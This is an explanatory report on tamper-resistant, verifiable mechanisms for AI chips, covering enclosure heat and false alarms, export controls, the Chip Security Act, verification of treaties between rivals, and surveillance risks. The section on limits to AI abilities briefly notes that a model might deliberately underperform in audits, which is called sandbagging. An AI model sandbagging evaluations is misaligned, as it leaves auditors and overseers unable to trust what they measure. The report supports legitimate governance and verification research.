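The circuit in the 2019 prototype gives off 0.6 watts of heat, while an AI chip gives off hundreds. There is room for a heatsink under the cover, but the heat still has to get out of a closed shell. The shell can't have ventilation slots because its mesh is designed to detect a 0.3 mm hole. The heat would have to pass through the cover, or coolant pipes would have to cross the security boundary and would need their own protection. O'Gara and colleagues list this among the problems researchers still have to solve.

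Heat also affects the measurements. An AI chip warms up quickly when a training job starts and cools when it stops, so the values would drift while the circuit was monitoring for sudden changes. Immler and colleagues calculated that each node would keep more than 3 bits of entropy even if the drift were three times what they measured. But the steps would have to be twice as wide again, so a drill would have to disturb a node about twice as much to change its value.

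Repairs are a harder problem. Opening the 2019 cover destroys the key, so not even the legitimate owner can service a device inside it. In a large cluster, where chips fail fairly often, technicians would have to swap whole sealed units and send the broken ones to someone authorized to open and reseal them. This may be acceptable if each unit is a single accelerator, but if the unit is a rack of 72 GPUs, one bad chip could put the other 71 out of service. O'Gara and colleagues think such drawbacks may be justified but want designers to limit them.

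### Larger enclosures

Smaller units are easier to replace, but they leave more of the cables between chips exposed. O'Gara and colleagues therefore also consider enclosures for whole servers and racks. The 2019 cover measured 14 by 14 cm. A server case 45 cm wide, 80 cm deep and 18 cm high has about 60 times that area. The prototype takes 0.38 seconds to measure one cover with low noise, so a server case would take about 23 seconds, although measuring many electrodes in parallel would be much faster. A larger mesh is also more likely to have a manufacturing defect.

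Error correction could hide an attack on a server with 60 covers. In the temperature tests, typically fewer than three to five nodes per cover gave wrong values, so 60 covers could produce well over a hundred errors. A single code that corrected all of them could also correct the 23 values changed by a drill, and the server would start normally. Designers could avoid this by deriving a separate key from each cover and requiring all 60 keys, but then one faulty cover would lock the whole server.

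Immler's NATO paper was mainly about products made in quantities of up to 100,000. Frontier developers often train a model on more than 100,000 chips, so a single cluster would use up an entire production run of that size if each chip had its own enclosure. If each enclosure instead held a server with eight chips, 100,000 enclosures would cover 800,000 chips.

Other researchers have tested a different method, anti-tamper radio, on a full-size server. It sends radio waves between antennas inside the case and detects changes in how they travel. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) reports that, in an earlier study, the method detected needles less than a millimeter thick in a 19-inch server under real-world conditions. Engineers can add the system to existing equipment and reset it after a repair, neither of which Immler's cover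 allows. The 2025 paper also describes open challenges, including the security of the radio signal.

Fraunhofer has continued to develop the PUF foil. *PUF-Based Tamper Protection for Global Satellite Navigation* (Huber, Sedlmaier and colleagues, 2025) presents a demonstrator with a more flexible foil and a smaller measuring circuit. The demonstrator shows that the foil can protect a working device, but a satellite navigation payload differs greatly from a GPU server in size and heat.

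### False alarms

If each enclosure raised one false alarm per million days, which would be excellent for a single device, a cluster of 100,000 enclosed chips would have one every ten days. If each raised one every 10,000 days (more than 27 years), the cluster would have ten a day.

A device can also fail to compute its key at startup even though nobody has tampered with it. Maringer and Hiller say this should happen no more than once in a million starts, or even once in a billion. If an operator restarted 100,000 chips, the chance that at least one would fail to compute its key would be about one in ten at the lower standard and one in 10,000 at the higher standard.

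The harm from a false alarm depends on what the device does next. If noise caused the failure, a second attempt will probably work, unless the device has already destroyed something.

### What the chip should do after tampering

An HSM usually responds to tampering by erasing its keys, because the keys are what the attacker wants. The owner of an AI chip may instead want its computing power. If the chip still works without its key, erasing the key stops it from signing false reports but leaves the owner with an unmonitored chip. O'Gara and colleagues therefore suggest erasing a key that the GPU needs in order to start. They also propose pairing components so that they work only with each other, since an attacker might move the GPU to another board.

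For a stronger response, the chip could permanently disable itself by blowing internal fuses, erasing the calibration data for its connections or physically destroying its silicon. This is harder to undo than the loss of a key, which the manufacturer might be able to replace after an inspection. But every false alarm would then disable an expensive chip. With a false alarm every ten days, the cluster in the example would lose about 36 chips a year.

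O'Gara and colleagues recommend combining several defenses that check one another, so that an attacker can't study and defeat them one at a time. An enclosure might combine a PUF mesh with radio monitoring and memory that erases itself. To reduce false alarms, the chip could erase its keys when one sensor reacts and disable itself only when two agree. This rule is an illustration and doesn't come from the paper. Its weakness is that an attacker who silences one sensor also prevents the chip from disabling itself.

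They also suggest varying the designs, for example by putting important parts of the security logic in reconfigurable circuits, so that a successful attack would work on only some of the chips. Replacement every two or three years would also help if each new generation fixed the known weaknesses. But each new enclosure would need its own heat and drilling tests, and O'Gara and colleagues note that existing protections have had little testing on high-performance AI chips. They suggest starting with FPGAs, chips that users can rewire through software, if chip designers won't cooperate. The 2019 prototype had space for an FPGA under its cover, but the researchers left that space empty.

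## Export controls, international agreements and the risk of surveillance

How much protection the hardware needs depends on how its reports will be used. Enforcing export controls is the use closest to becoming law. The United States restricts sales of powerful AI chips to China and some other countries, but there is evidence that smugglers still get large numbers through. O'Gara and colleagues think location verification would give honest owners a cheap way to show that they still have their chips.

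### Sparing third countries

If US officials suspect that smugglers are sending chips to China through a third country, and can't tell the smugglers from honest buyers, they may extend export controls to that whole country. With reliable location reports, they could instead see where each chip was and deactivate the ones in restricted countries. Honest customers could keep buying, and chip companies would have a reason to accept the checks because they would keep a market they might otherwise lose.

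In principle, a government that could monitor what chips were doing would have less need to keep them out of rival countries. But O'Gara and colleagues concede that rolling back existing controls might require extremely high confidence, and that governments would probably still want several layers of defense. They hope, more modestly, that hardware checks would make controls less likely to spread to more countries.

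Much depends on how accurate location checks are. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a country imports 50,000 chips and smugglers divert 1,000 of them. If a location check catches all 1,000 but also wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will flag another 490, so about a third of the flagged chips will be where they should be. Officials could follow up all 1,490 cases with questions and visits, but switching off all those chips automatically would be much harder to defend.

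### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require some form of check on exported AI chips. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. By July, lawmakers were moving to add the bill and two other export-control measures to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense bill. Beijing denounced the move, as Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

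On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signaled his support for the chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The bills needed only his approval to be added to the NDAA, the annual defense bill, Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than half a century, so the act was close to becoming law in early December, although its final wording was not yet public. Another of the three bills would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The ban would also make smuggling those chips more profitable.

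The Commerce Department could comply with the House committee's version of the Chip Security Act by ordering inspections, without requiring any new function on the chip. Rehman (2026), a blogger with no legal training, quotes the main provisions in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Within a year of enactment, the department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" that allows reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted a chip. The mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or physical security, and periodic audits at the customer's site also count. The department chooses among these options, and the techniques need only be feasible on the day the act becomes law.

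Rehman objects that inspections should be random or at very short notice, because a company that knows the date can move incriminating items beforehand. In a smuggling case, the company would have to hide that chips are missing, perhaps by borrowing some for the day. Attestation would help against this, since a borrowed chip can't sign with the missing chip's key.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, later said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could certainly meet the requirements. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review. Nvidia put nothing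 in writing and didn't respond when the magazine asked it to confirm the story.

The two statements may concern different tasks. Nvidia had declined to say whether Fleet Intelligence, its existing location tool, could prevent smuggling. Locating a cooperative customer's chip is much easier than getting a true answer from a smuggler.

On November 30, Nvidia decided to require this tool for neoclouds outside the United States. This was a shift from its past opposition to tighter controls, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commerce Department uses the tool's records in audits. Nvidia said that Congress and the administration should decide which chips may go to countries of concern, and how many. The requirement doesn't cover chips that smugglers buy through other kinds of companies.

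### The customer at the other end

A Chinese developer can use a chip remotely without smuggling it into China. At a hearing on December 3, Scott referred to reports that Chinese developers were remotely using advanced US chips located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, according to the transcript published by Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*. A location check wouldn't reveal this use, because it would correctly show that the chip was in Malaysia, for example, where its owner said it was, even though the person using it was in China.

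A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Nvidia says it is applying the new remote access rules worldwide, and it supports legislation to give them a firmer legal basis. To enforce such a rule, officials have to know who a data center's customers are, who owns those customers and how much computing each one buys. Location reports can help officials find the data center, and signed meter readings can confirm how heavily its chips were used. Officials have to identify the customer from contracts, payments and ownership records, and a developer could try to hide its identity by renting through a company registered elsewhere.

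The concern about remote use also weakens the argument for sparing third countries from export controls, because proof that the chips have stayed in Malaysia will not satisfy a government that wants to know who is using them remotely.

### Restraint between rivals

O'Gara and colleagues also want HEMs to support agreements in which competing companies or governments limit their AI development. Each side might prefer that both hold back but fear that the other is secretly continuing. The table gives invented payoffs for one side; the other side's are the same with the roles reversed.

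| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 3 | 0 |
| **Race** | 4 | 1 |

Each side scores 1 point more by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 1 point each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. Private assurances don't help, because a side that planned to cheat would give the same assurances. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Harack, Trager and colleagues use it as a comparison in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. They argue that without verification, states may be unable to reach deals that would benefit all of them.

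Verification changes the payoffs. Suppose the rival discovers cheating with probability $p$, early enough to start racing too. The cheater then gets 1 point with probability $p$ and 4 points otherwise, an average of $4 - 3p$. Holding back gives 3 points, so it is the better choice if $p$ is above one third. If a secret lead were worth 10 points instead of 4, the condition would become

$$3 > 10(1 - p) + p, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \tfrac{7}{9} \approx 78\%.$$

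The more valuable a secret lead is, the more reliable the verification has to be. O'Gara and colleagues expect that covertly evading a HEM could bring significant economic or military advantages, so an agreement on AI would probably need a high $p$.

Better verification has made an agreement possible before. Harack and colleagues point out that new ways of verifying missiles, developed toward the end of the Cold War, widened the range of possible arms-control deals and eventually led to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987.

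### The hardest setting for tamper resistance

Courts can fine companies that break the rules but can't reliably punish a major power. A state can also have its own laboratories spend months trying to defeat a chip's protections, and a method that works on one chip may work on every chip of the same design.

The two sides would also have to trust the same hardware. If a US company designed the chips, China would worry about hidden functions, while the United States would worry about tampering in China. O'Gara and colleagues note that the growing complexity of chips makes security features harder for an attacker to find, but also makes it harder for a defender to find a Trojan, a malicious circuit hidden in the chip.

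Even perfect protection can be bypassed by using chips already sold. Under the assumptions from the earlier compute accounting, 100,000 H100s without any HEM could complete a run of $10^{26}$ operations in 29 days. An agreement that monitored only new chips would miss the whole run. The ten authors therefore especially value mechanisms that engineers can add to existing chips. They assume that AI chips stay in service for about three years, but a government that wanted a secret cluster could keep old ones running for longer.

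Such a cluster would be hard to hide completely. Its chips alone would draw 70 megawatts, at about 700 watts each. Harack and colleagues consider satellite images and intelligence work useful for learning in general terms how a rival is investing in computing and electricity, but not for learning what its computers are doing.

### Separate devices and a shared data center

Harack and colleagues deliberately make pessimistic assumptions. They assume that developers can train large models across many data centers with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms may quickly increase what a given amount of compute can do. They also assume that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, which treaties may have to cover. O'Gara and colleagues treat distributed training as a problem that may grow, but Harack and colleagues plan for it from the start, so their scheme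 has to reach small data centers as well as large ones.

The Oxford report rates several kinds of agreement by whether states could verify them:

| Example of an agreement | Today | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Share AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
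| Pool resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computation in data centers | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Regulating computation in data centers is the task closest to the ten authors' proposals. One scheme in the Oxford report would verify compliance by installing narrow-purpose verification devices in data centers. States would also create a mutually verified data center, whose hardware and code both sides could check, to run computations without exposing the data. For example, a developer might send encrypted records of a training run there, and the other side would learn only whether the run had followed the rules.

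Both groups think chips are easier to control than data or algorithms, want to combine several methods and insist on protecting secrets, but they differ on which hardware to trust. O'Gara and colleagues mostly want AI chips to report on themselves, so the verifier has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Separate devices could come from a supplier that both sides accept, and engineers could attach them to chips already sold. A device with one narrow job should also be easier to inspect than a GPU. O'Gara and colleagues also consider a separate monitoring processor next to the AI chip, so the two approaches partly overlap.

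The Oxford scheme needs more political agreement, because rivals would have to agree on the devices, the shared facility and its location. Its "yes" after five years is also a forecast, and nobody has yet run such a system between two states that distrust each other.

### Limits on what AI can do

On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

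Chip data alone could not verify such limits, because meters measure the amount of computation rather than a model's abilities. An auditor would have to test the model itself, perhaps inside a TEE. The company could still submit a weaker model than its best one. The model might also deliberately perform badly, which is called sandbagging. Harack and colleagues list this among the open challenges in model evaluation.

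Chip data would be more useful for finding a model that the company had not presented. If signed reports accounted for all of the company's computing, the company would have little capacity left to train another model in secret. The auditor would need a complete list of the company's chips, including rented ones, and a way to tell training from serving customers. Otherwise the company could pass off a secret training run as customer use.

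### Privacy and the Clipper chip

A system that can check all of a company's computing is also a powerful means of surveillance, and an earlier attempt to build government access into hardware failed. In the 1990s, the US National Security Agency developed the Clipper chip for telecommunications equipment, with a backdoor that gave government agencies access to voice messages once they had established their authority. The government argued that this would help stop terrorists. Critics objected to the loss of privacy and to technical weaknesses that could lead to leaks, and the chip was never widely used. O'Gara and colleagues conclude that plans to monitor AI chips could fail in the same way without strong protections against abuse.

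Counting clock cycles reveals far less than listening in on a telephone call. Detailed workload verification, in which an outsider's program examines a model or its training data, is more like listening in. The authors respond mainly by keeping the scope narrow. Monitoring would apply only to high-performance data-center chips, and perhaps only where the danger is so great that no later penalty would be enough. For lesser harms, governments could punish developers afterward.

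Gaming GPUs would be exempt, so the rules would not affect most people's computers. But O'Gara and colleagues also mention reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that converted consumer graphics cards for AI work in data centers. Smugglers and cheaters would have a reason to buy exempt hardware.

### Leaks

Monitoring could make an AI race worse if the information it collected leaked. Competitors who learned of a breakthrough could copy it, and those who found themselves behind might take more risks to catch up. Even the fear of leaks could make a developer hurry. Drawing on work led by Lennart Heim, a researcher on compute governance, O'Gara and colleagues add that data shared with a government agency may become more vulnerable to leaks. The risk is greatest for military computing, which is already a major target for espionage.

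The authors want chips to disclose only narrowly specified facts, to as few people as possible, and ideally with the owner's knowledge and consent. Consent is straightforward when a company wants to prove that it has followed a rule. It means less if a company must agree to the disclosures to buy the chip, although the company would at least know what the chip was sending.

Another option is for the chip itself to enforce the rules by blocking forbidden work instead of reporting it, so less information would leave the data center. But the chip would have to detect forbidden work, and researchers don't yet know how to do this reliably when someone disguises it. A mistake would also stop legitimate work before any official had reviewed the case.

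### Who controls the controls

A regulator that can license chips or switch them off has power over everyone who depends on them. A hostile government or a hacker who took over the system could use it to disrupt legitimate AI work. O'Gara and colleagues recommend legal limits on the regulator, possibly in a country's constitution, along with judicial review, protection for whistleblowers and public reporting. They also note that authoritarian governments already have facial recognition and Internet censorship, so it is unclear how much HEMs would add. This argument applies less to countries that don't yet have such tools.

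Chip companies could gain power as well. The ten authors consider it an advantage that manufacturers might use HEMs to enforce their terms of service, for instance against customers who link cheaper gaming GPUs to train AI. Those customers might see this as a way to keep prices high.

One technical safeguard is to require several parties' approval for any change to the mechanism. A chip could hold the public keys of three governments and install an update only if all three signed it. No single government could then add a surveillance function, but any one of them could block the repair of a security flaw. Requiring two signatures out of three would remove this veto but allow two governments to overrule the third. The paper also recommends that officials review the rules at least once a year, and every additional signature would delay any resulting changes.

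Publishing the mechanism's design would let owners and foreign governments look for hidden functions. Chip designers may fear this would help competitors and attackers, so O'Gara and colleagues would publish only the mechanism and keep the rest of the chip secret. A rival state might want further evidence, because a published design doesn't prove that the factory followed it.

### Cost and delay

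HEMs need research, testing and perhaps extra parts. Leading AI chips are already so expensive that these costs might add only a small percentage to the price, but O'Gara and colleagues give no estimate.

Time may be the tighter limit, since the House version of the Chip Security Act allows one year, while mechanisms that need a new chip design could take several years to reach production. To meet that deadline, officials would have to rely on inspections, software and the security features that chips already have. These may be enough to check on a cloud company that wants to keep its supplier, but they would be much less effective against a state with its own laboratory.
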